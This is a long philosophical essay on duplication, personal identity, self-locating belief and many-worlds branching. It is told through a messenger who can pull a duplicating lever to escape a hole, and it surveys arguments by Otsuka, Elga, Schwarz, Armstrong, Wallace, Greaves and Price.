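The duplicate outside the hole is a replica, so the messenger may need to treat her differently from Lefty and Righty. Michael Otsuka defends this distinction in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, starting with a case of torture after fission. Surgeons cut the connections between the halves of your brain but leave both inside your skull, and a torturer then prods your legs with hot irons. You would be right to dread this. If the surgeons also moved the two halves into different bodies before the torture began, it would be strange for your dread to vanish when you learned about the move.

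Replication seems different. Suppose a machine is about to vaporise you painlessly and build two replicas. Otsuka thinks that if you heard one of them would spend the evening with the film star you had always longed for, you would feel envy rather than anticipation, and would beg the scientists to wait a few hours.

Otsuka argues that an object can cease to exist by turning into something else, as an amoeba does when it divides. On his view, you become each of the two people after fission because a part of your mind that could already support a person goes on to support one. No such part of you continues in a replica, who only replaces you. He thinks this explains why fission is so close to ordinary survival and replication so far from it, which Unger and Johnston leave unexplained.

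Parfit would ask why it should matter whether memories travel through nerves or through wires. Otsuka answers that people think of themselves as things that have experiences, not as a series of experiences, and the wires carry over only the series. He also appeals to Bernard Williams's case of someone who is about to lose all his memories and his whole character and then wake in extreme pain. Most people would still dread the pain, although they would have no psychological connection with the person who felt it. This is good evidence about how people ordinarily care about themselves, but weaker evidence that Parfit is wrong, since, as Otsuka acknowledges, Parfit was trying to change how they care rather than describe it.

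Others have also made the point about causes. Unger (1990), in *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, complains that Lewis, Nozick, Parfit and Shoemaker vastly underrated the importance of physical continuity. *Fission and the Fear of Death* (2026) accepts Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters, but objects that he never clearly explained the right kind of cause, and that this becomes critical when we ask what a replica is worth.

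The messenger therefore needs to know how the machine works. The table shows the weights she gives to the woman outside and the woman below, in that order, first for a machine that divides her evenly and then for the lever that builds a replica. The numbers in brackets are break-even probabilities, calculated with the usual values of 100 for the message, 40 for being outside and −20 for the hole.

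| What the messenger believes | The machine divides her | The lever builds a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause of relation R will do, and successors add up | 1 and 1 (0.875) | 1 and 1 (0.875) |
| Any cause will do, and successors average out | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.8125) | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.8125) |
| She must be or become the successor, and successors add up | 1 and 1 (0.875) | 0 and 1 (0.625) |
| Physical continuity matters, and a split keeps three quarters of what matters | 0.75 and 0.75 (about 0.84) | 0 and 1 (0.625) |
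| Any cause will do, but only for a sole successor | 0 and 0 (0.75) | 0 and 0 (0.75) |

A weight of 0 for the replica means only that the messenger should not look forward to the replica's freedom as if it were her own. Otsuka allows that concern for another person can be stronger than concern for oneself, as when a parent would rather suffer torture than let a child suffer it. A messenger who felt that way about her replica would have a reason to pull the lever unrelated to survival.

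Every break-even probability in the table is above 0.5, so at the original odds all of these messengers should pull the lever. A messenger who believes that neither woman will be her should prefer the climb only if she also regards ceasing to exist as more than twice as bad as staying in the hole.

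## Which one will I be?

The messenger may feel that she can't decide whether to pull the lever until she knows which of the two women she will be. She could ask this before pulling it, or she could ask afterwards, with her eyes still closed, which woman she is. She is missing a fact about her situation only in the second case.

*Duplication versus probability* dismisses the question of which woman the messenger will be as meaningless, because she already knows everything the lever will do. Whether she will get out by climbing depends on something she can't yet know, such as whether the wires will hold, but no further information about the lever would help her answer which woman she will be.

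"Meaningless" may be too strong, because some theories of personal identity do answer the question. If a person goes where her body goes, the messenger will be the woman below. If duplication ends her existence, she will be neither. Zuboff (1990) claims in *One Self* that one person can have two bodies and wake up in two places, just as someone with a divided brain has two unconnected fields of awareness. On his view, she will be both. But none of these answers is "one or the other, with a 50% chance of each". If the messenger can't decide between the theories, her uncertainty is about philosophy rather than about what the lever will do.

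Armstrong suggests that the question feels pressing because a sense of personal identity helps people plan and stops them from jumping out of windows in the belief that somebody else will hit the ground. But our ancestors never encountered duplicates of themselves, so we have little reason to trust the feeling when we think about copying.

### With her eyes closed

After the messenger pulls the lever, there are two women, and each can reasonably wonder where she is standing. She may know everything about the hole, the lever and both women, and still not know which woman she is. Philosophers call this *self-locating uncertainty*, and the men in Tappenden's dark rooms had it too. Unlike the question before the split, the question of which woman she is has an answer that each can discover by opening her eyes.

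Armstrong doubts that we can give this uncertainty a probability. He challenges the idea with a lever that creates a million more duplicates after five seconds. A woman who judges by counting then suddenly becomes almost sure that she is outside. She could have predicted exactly when this change would happen, so by the Reflection Principle she should have been almost sure from the start. Either counting is the wrong way to set these probabilities, or duplication can change what it is reasonable to believe without giving anyone new evidence.

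### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga defends counting each copy as equally likely to be you. Dr. Evil is about to bomb the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him, who is in a replica of his base and having exactly the same experiences. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that whoever is reading the message should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

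A predicament, in Elga's sense, is the situation of being a particular person at a particular time in a completely specified world. Under Elga's indifference principle, you should give two predicaments equal *credence*, or degree of belief, if they belong to the same world and feel exactly alike from the inside. A brain in a vat could have experiences just like yours, but the principle applies only if you think that brain exists in the same world as you, so the mere possibility of one doesn't make it 50% likely that you are a brain in a vat.

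Elga argues for the principle with a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. Al and the duplicate wake up in exactly similar rooms. Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night. The toss has no effect on the duplication, so it shouldn't change what Al thinks about who he is. Elga then makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

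1. He should think heads is 10% likely.
2. If he learned that he was Al, he should still think heads was 10% likely.
3. If he learned that either he was Al and the coin had landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it had landed tails, he should still think heads was 10% likely.

By claim 2, "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". By claim 3, "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since they total 90%, each has a probability of 45%. "Heads, and I am Al" is a ninth as likely, at 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads, and I am the duplicate". Al should therefore think there is a 50% chance that he is Al, the sum of 45% for tails and 5% for heads.

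Claim 3 is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with another case, in which the researchers let only one man wake up. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows exactly what claim 3 describes. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake up in this state however it landed. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But whoever woke up would draw the same conclusion, and nine times out of ten he would be wrong.

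Someone who already favours being the original needn't accept this. Suppose Al would be 90% confident of being Al after an ordinary duplication. Then his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. These are equal, so the man who wakes should think heads is 50% likely. Elga rejects answers like this because the coin had a known 10% chance of landing heads, but they are consistent. His argument will persuade only people who already agree that waking up gives Al no evidence about the coin.

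Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts that Al should treat the two possibilities alike but denies that he must give each exactly 50%. He might instead have only a range of credences, such as 20% to 80% for each. Weatherson compares Al to Jane, who knows nothing about the six horses in a race but knows that her neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to decide which one to back. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on two only if horse two won. She had precise odds for the die, but now she is as unsure about it as she is about the race. Similarly, when Al wakes in the coma case, he learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al. If he has no precise odds for being Al, he no longer has any for the coin.

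Weatherson also imagines infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers. If every number is equally likely, each must have a probability of zero, even though each duplicate is certain to have some number. He doesn't think this refutes Elga's view, but he counts it as good evidence against it.

### Keeping the beliefs you had

*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz, 2025) gives a different reason for rejecting an even split. On Monday you start to build a copy of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. Schwarz is willing to grant that your evidence on Friday fits the brain's situation as well as it fits yours. But he thinks you should stay confident that you are an ordinary person, because you were confident of this on Monday and have since learned nothing that you would have counted then as a reason for doubt.

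If being duplicated could change your credences, you could abuse it. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that might be cancer, and you have somebody make a hundred copies of you, each with a harmless cyst. If you then divided your credence equally among being the original and being each of the copies, you would be at least 99% confident that your own lump was harmless. Elga is uneasy about a similar consequence of his view, that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in the same mental state as his own, each facing torture if it *did* surrender, and the Force could have replied with thousands more.

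Schwarz also describes a bet that seems to guarantee a loss. Before somebody duplicates you, you pay 90 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if you once went to school. Afterwards you think there is only a 50% chance that you are the one who went to school, so you sell the ticket back for 60 cents and lose 30 cents overall.

This is less damaging if the duplicate can bet too. Selling the ticket for 60 cents is equivalent to paying 40 cents for a new ticket that is worth a dollar if you did *not* go to school. If your duplicate also buys one, he makes 60 cents, and the two of you together are 30 cents ahead. Schwarz is right about the loss if, as he stipulates, you care only about your own money. But a person who cared equally about both people's money would have nothing to regret.

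Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, find that indifference may make us doubt nearly everything if the universe contains many Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and have false memories of lives like ours. They also find that favouring some predicaments over others leads to puzzles about how our beliefs should follow known chances and the beliefs we expect to have later.

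### Do extra copies make a hypothesis more likely?

Elga's principle compares people within a single world, so it doesn't settle whether we should think a world more likely because it has more copies of us in it. *The Farrington Cases* discusses a puzzle about this from Weatherson's weblog. Farrington thinks it is 50% likely to be after 4:30, and 50% likely that a coin landed tails. He then learns that researchers create a brain-in-a-vat duplicate of him at 4:30 today if and only if the coin landed tails. Marc Zazzaro gave one set of probabilities for this case, while Weatherson and Cian Dorr argued for another.

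| Possibility | Zazzaro | Weatherson and Dorr |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4:30, heads | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Before 4:30, tails | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| After 4:30, heads | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| After 4:30, tails, and he is the original | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| After 4:30, tails, and he is the duplicate | 1/8 | 1/5 |

Both columns satisfy Elga's principle because they assign equal probability to the original and his duplicate. They differ in whether the duplicate's share comes from the original's probability alone or from that of all the other possibilities.

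*The Farrington Cases* supports Zazzaro's method. Suppose Farrington's watch and all the clocks around him show just after noon, so he thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it is after 4:30. He then learns that the researchers are going to make a million duplicates instead of one. If each duplicate counts as much as the original, Farrington should become about 99.8% confident that it is after 4:30 and that all the clocks are wrong. On Zazzaro's method, the chance stays at one in a thousand.

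Weatherson argued that if someone reliable told Farrington he was the original, he should assign a probability of 1/4 to each of the four remaining possibilities. He would do so if he had started with 1/5 for each of the five possibilities. If he had started with Zazzaro's numbers, his confidence that it is after 4:30 would drop from 1/2 to 3/7. *The Farrington Cases* replies that his confidence should drop. If you knew you had a 99% chance of turning into a frog at 4:30 and found that you weren't a frog, you should become much more confident that it was still before 4:30.

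Dorr imagined that the researchers make the duplicate straight after the toss, however the coin lands. There are then eight equally likely possibilities. If Farrington learns that he can be the duplicate only if the coin landed tails and it is after 4:30, five remain, and they should still be equally likely. Dorr thought the actual case was similar enough to have the same answer.

The reply uses two coins, both showing heads. If you toss one, and toss the other only if the first lands tails, the chance that both end up heads is 1/2. If you toss both, and someone rules out the result "first heads, second tails", the chance that both are heads is 1/3. The same three results are possible either way, but with different probabilities. Farrington's case is more like the first procedure, since there is no duplicate unless the coin lands tails, and the reply seems a good answer to Dorr.

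In *The broken duplication machine*, Schwarz describes a case that is harder to settle. Fred buys a cheap duplication machine from a batch in which half are broken. A working machine turns him into two men, one coming out on the left and one on the right. A broken machine leaves him as he is, and he comes out on a random side. Fred comes out on the left. How confident should he be that his machine works?

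Schwarz's answer is 1/2. This was Fred's credence beforehand, and coming out on the left is no better evidence that the machine works than coming out on the right would have been. If either result made him more confident, he could become almost certain that the machine worked just by using it repeatedly. Now suppose Ted is watching from the left. He is certain to see a Fred come out on his side if the machine works, but has only a 50% chance of seeing one if it is broken, so when he sees Fred, his credence should rise to 2/3. Ted and Fred can then tell each other everything they know, and it seems that neither will learn anything relevant.

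Fred might reply that he knows something Ted can't, which is that *he himself* is on the left. With his eyes closed, he would have thought this 50% likely whether or not the machine worked, so it seems to be no evidence either way. Schwarz objects that Fred is assuming he is one of the Freds, which is itself more likely if there are two. If nobody exists except Ted and whoever comes out of the machine, Fred's evidence favours a working machine by 4 to 3. As more bystanders are added, the odds approach 2 to 1, which matches Ted's probability of 2/3. Schwarz concludes that Fred should keep his probability at 1/2 even though his present evidence supports a higher one.

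One of Schwarz's readers objected that, by this reasoning, Ted should treat being Ted as evidence that the machine is broken. The reader thought people have to take who they are for granted before they can have any evidence. That would explain why Fred stays at 1/2, but he and Ted would still disagree after sharing everything they know.

Schwarz's later paper describes a case in which the two answers are further apart. A coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. If it does, you wake up in one of a hundred rooms and 99 copies of your friend Pedro wake up in the others. If it lands tails, there are 99 of you and one Pedro. You wake up and find that you aren't Pedro. Schwarz thinks you should still be 99% confident of heads, but if you assume you were equally likely to be in any of the hundred rooms, the answer is 50%.

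Suppose everyone who wakes up as you can now bet a dollar at even odds on heads. There is a 99% chance that one person wins a dollar and a 1% chance that 99 people lose a dollar each. If you care about the total winnings, you should bet as if heads were 50% likely, which makes you indifferent to the bet. If you care about the average winnings per person, you should bet as if heads were 99% likely, which makes the bet worth 98 cents.

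### One choice for every copy

Armstrong proposed Anthropic Decision Theory for choices like these. It starts from how people count the money and never assigns a probability to being one copy rather than another. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes into account that the reasoner exists.) The theory uses the ordinary probability of events such as coin tosses, what the agent values, and the fact that identical copies facing identical choices will choose alike. The agent then picks whatever she would want all the copies to do.

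Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and makes one copy of a woman if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each copy wakes without knowing how it landed, and can buy a ticket for £x that pays £1 if it was tails. If the copies want to maximize their total winnings, they should consider that they will buy one losing ticket after heads but two winning tickets after tails. The expected total is:

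½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive as long as x is less than 2/3, so they should pay up to about 67 pence. If they want to maximize their average winnings instead, it makes no difference that there are two winners after tails:

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

They should now pay no more than 50 pence. At 60 pence, buying the ticket gains 10 pence under one way of counting and loses 10 pence under the other, even though everyone agrees about the coin.

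Copies with an impersonal goal, who give all their winnings to the same cause, should use the total. The woman could choose this policy before the machine copies her, and her copies would have no reason to abandon it, because they want what she wanted. Armstrong argues that even if the machine makes the copies from scratch, with no earlier woman, they should still choose the same way, because they face the same options with the same results.

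A copy will pay up to 67 pence if she thinks tails is 1/2 likely and takes responsibility for both purchases, or if she thinks tails is 2/3 likely and considers only her own purchase, so we can't tell from her limit which probability she believes. If she both thinks tails is 2/3 likely and takes responsibility for both purchases, she will pay up to 80 pence. At that price the copies lose 20 pence on average each time they play, because she has counted the second copy twice. Armstrong's method avoids this mistake by including the number of copies only once in the calculation.

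Copies who average welfare have to decide whose welfare to include before they can set a price. If they include eight other people as well as themselves, their price limit rises from 50 to about 64 pence, and it approaches 67 as the population grows.

### Selfish copies

For selfish copies, the theory's answer depends on whether their selfishness is physical or psychological. Suppose the machine has two possible bodies for its copies. It uses both if the coin lands tails, and picks one at random if it lands heads. A physically selfish copy, who identifies with her own body, loses nothing if the coin lands heads and the machine uses the other body. For her the ticket is worth ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x), so she should pay up to 2/3. A psychologically selfish copy cares about whoever exists after heads, whichever body the machine uses. For her the ticket is worth ½ − x, as it was for the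 copies who average, so she should pay up to 1/2.

These results are easier to dispute. Selfish copies want different things, so the woman can't simply settle on a policy for them in advance. Armstrong relies instead on a principle that agents should make the same choice whenever their linked choices lead to the same payoffs. He admits that causal decision theorists could object, because they count only what a choice causes, and one copy's choice does not cause another's. He also notes that the physically selfish calculation includes a world in which the copy doesn't exist, and he is unsure whether anyone can reason as if she didn't know she existed. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept.

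Dr. Evil is selfish too, and he can't avoid Elga's question just by planning ahead. Before the message arrived, he could have resolved never to surrender, since he didn't care what happened to any duplicate. But the man now reading the message may be the duplicate, and if so he has no reason to keep a resolution that gets him tortured for Dr. Evil's benefit.

### Running before she looks

The messenger can avoid this question if she cares only about the message, since the lever guarantees delivery whichever woman she will be. She doesn't need to know which woman she is afterwards either, even if she has to act with her eyes closed. Suppose both women hear an enemy patrol approaching above ground. If they run at once, the woman outside will escape with the message, and the woman below will run into a wall and break her nose. If they stop to look first, the patrol will catch the woman outside.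 Both should run. They should run even if the machine has also put a million duplicates at the bottom of other holes, so that by Elga's principle each woman should be almost certain that she is about to hit a wall. They should also run if each follows Schwarz's advice and stays confident that she is the original, still in her hole.

A woman who cares only about herself can't ignore these arguments. If capture is worth −100 to her and a broken nose −5, and she thinks she has an even chance of being outside, she should run. But if she is confident she is at the bottom of a hole, whether because she remembers falling into one or because a million others have the same memory, she should open her eyes.

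## Does quantum branching count as duplication?

The lever that duplicates people is hypothetical, but if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, something very like duplication happens to everyone all the time.

Quantum mechanics describes a particle before a measurement as a combination of possible results, each with a number called its amplitude. The *Born rule* turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their size. If "up" has an amplitude of 0.8 and "down" has 0.6, the probability of measuring up is 0.64 and the probability of measuring down is 0.36. On the traditional account, the measurement makes one result real and gets rid of the other.

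In 1957, Hugh Everett proposed leaving out this last step. On his view, now known as the *many-worlds interpretation*, both results occur. After the measurement, one version of the physicist has seen up and another has seen down, on separate *branches* of the world that hardly affect each other. Each branch has a *weight*, which is its squared amplitude, and the weights add up to one. The weights equal the Born rule's probabilities, but it is hard to see what they could be probabilities of if both results are certain to occur.

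### Armstrong's doubt

In *Duplication versus probability*, Armstrong uses the lever to cast doubt on many-worlds. Having argued that duplication is not probability, he adds that weighted duplication seems no different from ordinary duplication, since nobody can observe the weight of her own branch rising or falling. Yet our experience matches what we would expect if the weights were probabilities. Chairs stay solid and people don't pass through walls, although many-worlds implies that the opposite happens in branches of tiny weight. This puzzles Armstrong and has moved him towards rival interpretations.

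Suppose a physicist measures ten particles, each with a weight of 0.9 for up. Each of the 1,024 possible series of results occurs on some branch. As with ten rounds of ordinary splitting, 672 of them contain four, five or six ups, but these have only about 1% of the total weight. The 56 series with eight or more ups have 93% of the weight, and real physicists nearly always get results like these. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) makes the same point about long series, where almost all observers would see the Born rule fail if we counted them one by one. So if a branch is just one more copy, our observations are extremely unlikely.

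The reader who had complained about Armstrong's essay saw how the conclusion followed but rejected at least one earlier step. Duplicating someone within a universe might differ from duplicating the whole universe. The reader did not say which difference mattered, but the messenger's story suggests one.

### A quantum coin in the hole

Suppose the machine in the hole contains a quantum coin instead of a duplicator. It measures a particle with equal weights for up and down. If the result is up, it lifts the messenger out and she reaches the general. If the result is down, it burns out and leaves her where she is.

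If many-worlds is true, the coin toss, like the lever, leaves one woman outside and one inside, both of whom remember falling in. But the coin toss also duplicates the general and his army. After the lever has worked, both women live in the same world as one general, and the woman inside knows that he will hear the news. After the coin toss, the woman inside is on a branch where nobody reaches the general and his army marches into the ambush.

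If she cares about the army's fate on each branch in proportion to the branch's weight, the coin is worth 50, the same as the climb and half as much as the lever. The climb may itself be a quantum coin toss, if atomic-scale events determine whether the wires hold. She should still pull the lever, because it gets the message through on both kinds of branch.

A messenger whose only concern is thirst has less reason to treat the coin and the lever differently. Either way, only one of the two women drinks, and if the messenger gives each woman half weight, she values the two devices equally.

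Armstrong's proof that duplication is not probability therefore depends on a lever that copies the messenger but not the general. If the lever copied the whole country onto a distant planet, so that one general heard the news and the other didn't, even a selfless messenger could not regard pulling it as a sure success. Quantum branching copies everything in this way, so the lever example doesn't show that branching is unlike chance.

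But this answers only part of Armstrong's doubt. Suppose the coin has a weight of 0.9 for up. Its value under the Born rule is now 90, although there is still one kind of branch where the general hears and one where he doesn't. We need a reason for the messenger to care more about the first kind.

David Deutsch once held a view on which quantum branching duplicates nobody. As *Quantum fractionalism* (2019) explains, he postulated an infinite collection of universes that are exactly alike until the measurement, after which 90% of them contain the result "up" and 10% contain "down". The messenger has always been in one universe and doesn't know which kind it is. The coin is then an ordinary gamble, but only because Deutsch assumed those proportions. He later gave up the view.

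### Deriving the weights from rational choice

In 1999, Deutsch argued instead that a rational person who believes in many-worlds has to bet as if the weights were probabilities. Wallace defended the argument in *Everettian Rationality*, on the condition that we assume many-worlds from the start. He then developed it into a full proof in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009).

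The proof begins with the case where up and down have equal weight. One bet pays a prize on up, and another pays the same prize on down. Suppose that after either bet, everyone throws away the apparatus, so that nothing records which result brought the prize. Both bets then leave the world in the same physical state, with a winner in branches that carry half the weight and a loser in the rest. Since nobody minds losing the record, and nobody can rationally prefer a state to itself, the two bets must be equally good.

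Now suppose up has a weight of 2/3 and pays the prize. The winner can make a pointless further measurement that divides her branch into two branches of weight 1/3 each. There are now three branches of equal weight, two with a prize and one without, which is equivalent to betting on two of three equally weighted results. If the winner doesn't care about the extra measurement, the original bet must be just as good as this one, so a weight of 2/3 should count for twice as much as a weight of 1/3. Wallace extends the reasoning to any weights and any prizes.

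Two of his axioms, branching indifference and *diachronic consistency*, together rule out counting branches. Branching indifference lets the winner of a bet ignore a pointless measurement made afterwards. Diachronic consistency requires a person's preferences before a split to agree with those her successors will have after it. If branches are counted, a quantum coin that pays on up is worth half the prize, but two thirds of it if the winner afterwards makes a pointless measurement that splits her branch in two. By the same count, the messenger could improve her prospects by resolving to make such a measurement once she was safely out.

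The philosopher David Albert suggested, as a joke with a serious purpose, that we might care about branches in proportion to how fat we are on them, because there is more of us there. Wallace replies that such a person would want her successors to overeat on the good branches and diet on the bad ones, whatever they wanted, and would need to hire minders to make them do it.

Wallace also argues that branches have no definite number. Physicists separate branches by *decoherence*, in which a system's surroundings stop different results from interfering with one another. This happens gradually, and how finely to divide the outcome is partly a choice. A slightly different division can greatly change the number of branches while barely changing each result's total weight. So nobody could act on a preference for more branches.

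These arguments don't apply to the lever. When it works, there are exactly two women, and anyone can count them. Wallace also distinguishes the cases. He thinks it may be callous to make a copy of yourself, send him to do something dangerous and stop him from shirking, but he doesn't think it irrational. An isolated conflict between a person and her copy leaves the rest of her life intact. But if many-worlds is true, people branch constantly, and someone in conflict with her successors at every split could never carry out a plan. Even if Wallace's proof succeeds, a messenger can treat branching like chance and still give full weight to both women after pulling the lever.

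Sebens and Carroll also end up treating branches and copies differently, but they start from what a person should believe. Their physicist has already branched but has not yet looked at the result, like Tappenden's men in the dark. *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023) sets out their main principle, which is roughly that what she should believe about her location depends only on the parts of the universe that contain someone in her internal state. Sebens and Carroll argue that this gives the Born weights for branches, and that a stronger version gives equal probabilities for ordinary copies. *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014) raises the worry that branching is too fuzzy for such questions, and concludes that their attempt probably fails because of the difficulties.

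Wallace's proof has drawn objections too. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) points out that he proves only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, which leaves open whether we should accept them. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) denies that the result makes it rational to bet by the Born rule. It also warns that the argument may be circular, because physicists treat branches as separate on the grounds that the interference between them is tiny, and ignoring tiny weights may itself require the Born rule. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) argues that many-worlds must assume the Born rule, deduce it or infer it from experience, and that it can do none of these.

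### Weight as a measure of care

Greaves agrees with Deutsch and Wallace about how to act but disagrees about the reason. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, she argues, much as Armstrong does about the lever, that a person who knows they will branch has nothing to be uncertain about. In her view, the weight of a branch measures how much the person should care about what happens on it. They can think of a heavier branch as containing more of their successor, but not a greater number of successors.

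Greaves doubts that an argument could force this attitude on someone who lacked it. Earlier versions of the proof assumed that a rational person doesn't care how an experimenter carries out a measurement, provided the particle, the quantity measured and the prizes are the same. But one method might produce two branches and another a hundred, so a person who cared about the number of successors would care which method was used. Greaves rejects counting branches because their number is not well defined, and she knows of no other sensible rival to the Born rule. She is therefore willing to accept the rule as more or less basic, as most of us accept concern for our own future without proof.

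The messenger can use her proposal to work out what a coin with a weight of 0.9 is worth. But it may not help Armstrong's physicist explain why she keeps finding herself among the 56 series and not the other 968, because caring less about the 968 doesn't make them rarer.

Greaves conjectures that the right pattern of care would also justify treating our observations as evidence for quantum mechanics. Someone who cares about the up branches to degree 0.9 should pay up to 90 pence for a bet that returns a pound on them. If she changes her confidence in the theory after seeing a result, but breaks the standard rule for learning from evidence, a bookmaker could offer her a series of bets, each acceptable to her at the time, that would leave her poorer on every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against someone who thinks the result is irrelevant and doesn't change her confidence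 at all. Armstrong could be that person, since he doubts whether results on a branch can support many-worlds.

### Caring about the whole spread

Price objects that many-worlds gives people something new to care about. If many-worlds is true, all the alternative outcomes exist, rather than just one, so a person can have preferences about how good and bad outcomes are distributed. Rationality doesn't require her to prefer the distribution with the highest weighted sum.

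Price gives several examples of other preferences. Someone might buy a quantum lottery ticket at terrible odds because one of her successors is certain to win the jackpot, while most of them lose only a trivial amount. Many parents would rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than leave $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, even though the unequal will makes no child poorer. A person could dislike inequality among seven branches in the same way.

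He also asks why a branch's low weight should make the suffering in it matter less. A patient facing an ordinary operation worries little about the unlikely outcome of waking with no legs, because he is confident that it won't happen to anybody, but if many-worlds is true, it will happen to somebody. Price's swimmer would not feel much better about his legless twin on learning that the twin was on a branch of very low weight.

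Wallace replies that people who worry about unlucky successors can treat bad outcomes as much worse than they did before and still maximize the weighted sum. But he says they can't reject every action that leads to suffering on some branch, however small its weight. That rule would require infinitely fine distinctions between actions. It would also be useless as a guide, since even staying in bed leads to branches of tiny weight where the ceiling falls in.

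This is a good answer to the worry about suffering, but it doesn't deal with the seven children. The seventh gets $1,000 under either will, so no adjustment to the value of $1,000 can explain why a parent prefers one will to the other. Wallace might reuse his reply to Adam Elga's case of a student who prefers physics to history but would like one successor to study each. Wallace asks what would stop the historian from switching to physics, since switching wouldn't harm the physicist on the other branch. If she would switch, her preferences before and after the split conflict. If she wouldn't, then history chosen by a quantum coin is a different reward from history chosen in the ordinary way, and the theory can give it a higher value. Similarly, $1,000 might be a different reward when others have more. But letting the value of what happens on one branch depend on what happens on all the others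 would concede Price's point.

Greaves also replies that, even without branching, someone could rank gambles in any order she liked without contradicting herself, and we would still call her irrational if she broke the usual axioms. Price answers that the cases differ because a gamble in a single world has only one real outcome to care about, whereas all the branches are real.

Roko's essay *MWI, copies and probability* imagines throwing a grenade with a quantum detonator at a man who says he doesn't value copies of himself. In branches with half the total weight, it kills him instantly, and in the rest it gives him $100. If he finds himself holding the money, should he thank the thrower or accuse him of attempted murder? Wei Dai commented that many people value their copies on other branches, don't value copies far away in space, and think they ought to treat both kinds alike. They have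 to give up one of these views. One commenter thought the example showed nothing about copies, because people would feel the same about a grenade with an ordinary random detonator. That suggests people already think of branching as a kind of chance.

The messenger in the hole could instead want only that *some* general, on some branch, hears the news. The coin is then as good as the lever. But so is going to sleep, because there will be branches of tiny weight on which a passing shepherd finds her or the wires fall into her lap. If she wants a goal that gives her a reason to get up, she has to care about the total weight of the branches the message reaches.

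She need not value armies in proportion to the weight of their branches. Suppose she values informing a share *w* of the total weight at 100 × √*w*, so that the first armies saved matter more than the last. The fair quantum coin is then worth about 71 to her, between the climb's 50 and the lever's 100. She would choose it over an ordinary gamble with a 60% chance of getting the message through on every branch. But if the result is down and she is still in the hole, rescuing the army on her own branch adds only 29, because she also counts the army already safe on the other branch. She would therefore take less trouble to warn the soldiers above her than if there had been no coin. Anyone who finds that morally unacceptable should treat the coin like the climb.

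## Will the copies do what they were made for?

A perfect lever always creates a duplicate of the messenger outside the hole, but the duplicate still has to carry the message. In the versions so far, she has always run straight to the general, and has come back with a rope when one was needed. She starts with every memory and wish the messenger had when pulling the lever, and what she does next depends on whether those wishes are about the messenger.

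If the messenger wanted the general to hear the news, both women now want him to hear it. They agree about which risks are worth taking, so the woman below can trust the woman above as much as she trusted herself.

Suppose instead that the messenger was running for the money, and her wish was "that the general pays me". Both women inherit this wish word for word, but "me" refers to whichever woman has the wish. The duplicate therefore delivers the message to earn the pay and keeps all of it. The woman in the hole gets nothing, even if she has a moral claim to a share.

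The problem is worse if the wish was "that I get out of this hole", because for the duplicate it has already come true. She has no selfish reason to visit the general, and even less to come back with a rope. One reader of *Duplication versus probability* wondered whether an army of duplicates was supposed to form a human ladder, and thought it seemed unpleasant. The duplicates would bear most of that discomfort, even though they would all be outside already.

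A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* compares pulling the lever to copying a number from one computer's memory to another's. If the number gives the position of some data in the first computer's files, it will refer to different data on a computer with different files. Climbing out of the hole is like moving the whole computer across the room, which doesn't change which data the number refers to.

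Not all selfish wishes have to work this way. In the essay, Wei Dai considers ways to design a selfish agent. One design values only the agent's own perceptions, so each woman would care only about what she herself sees and feels. Another starts by caring about everyone, then stops caring about anyone whose observations differ from its own. Two women of this kind would care about each other until they opened their eyes and one saw sky and the other dirt.

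A designer could also write a fixed, detailed description of the agent into its goals. If the description specified the body that fell into the hole, the duplicate would devote herself to the woman below. If it specified a character and a set of memories, it would fit both women, and each would care about both. In either case, the two women would want the same things. Wei Dai points out that humans don't start out this way, because a newborn's brain contains no such description, but he allows that we might have turned ourselves into such agents later.

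### Two women and a paymaster

Selfish successors can also harm each other. Suppose somebody has rescued the woman below, and both women go to the camp to collect the pay. The paymaster puts them in separate tents and asks each whether she wants to share the money or claim all of it. If both offer to share, each gets 3 gold coins. If only one claims all of it, she gets 5 and the other gets none. If both do, the paymaster spends most of the money on lawyers, and each gets 1.

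| What a woman gets | The other shares | The other claims |
|---|---|---|
| She shares | 3 | 0 |
| She claims | 5 | 1 |

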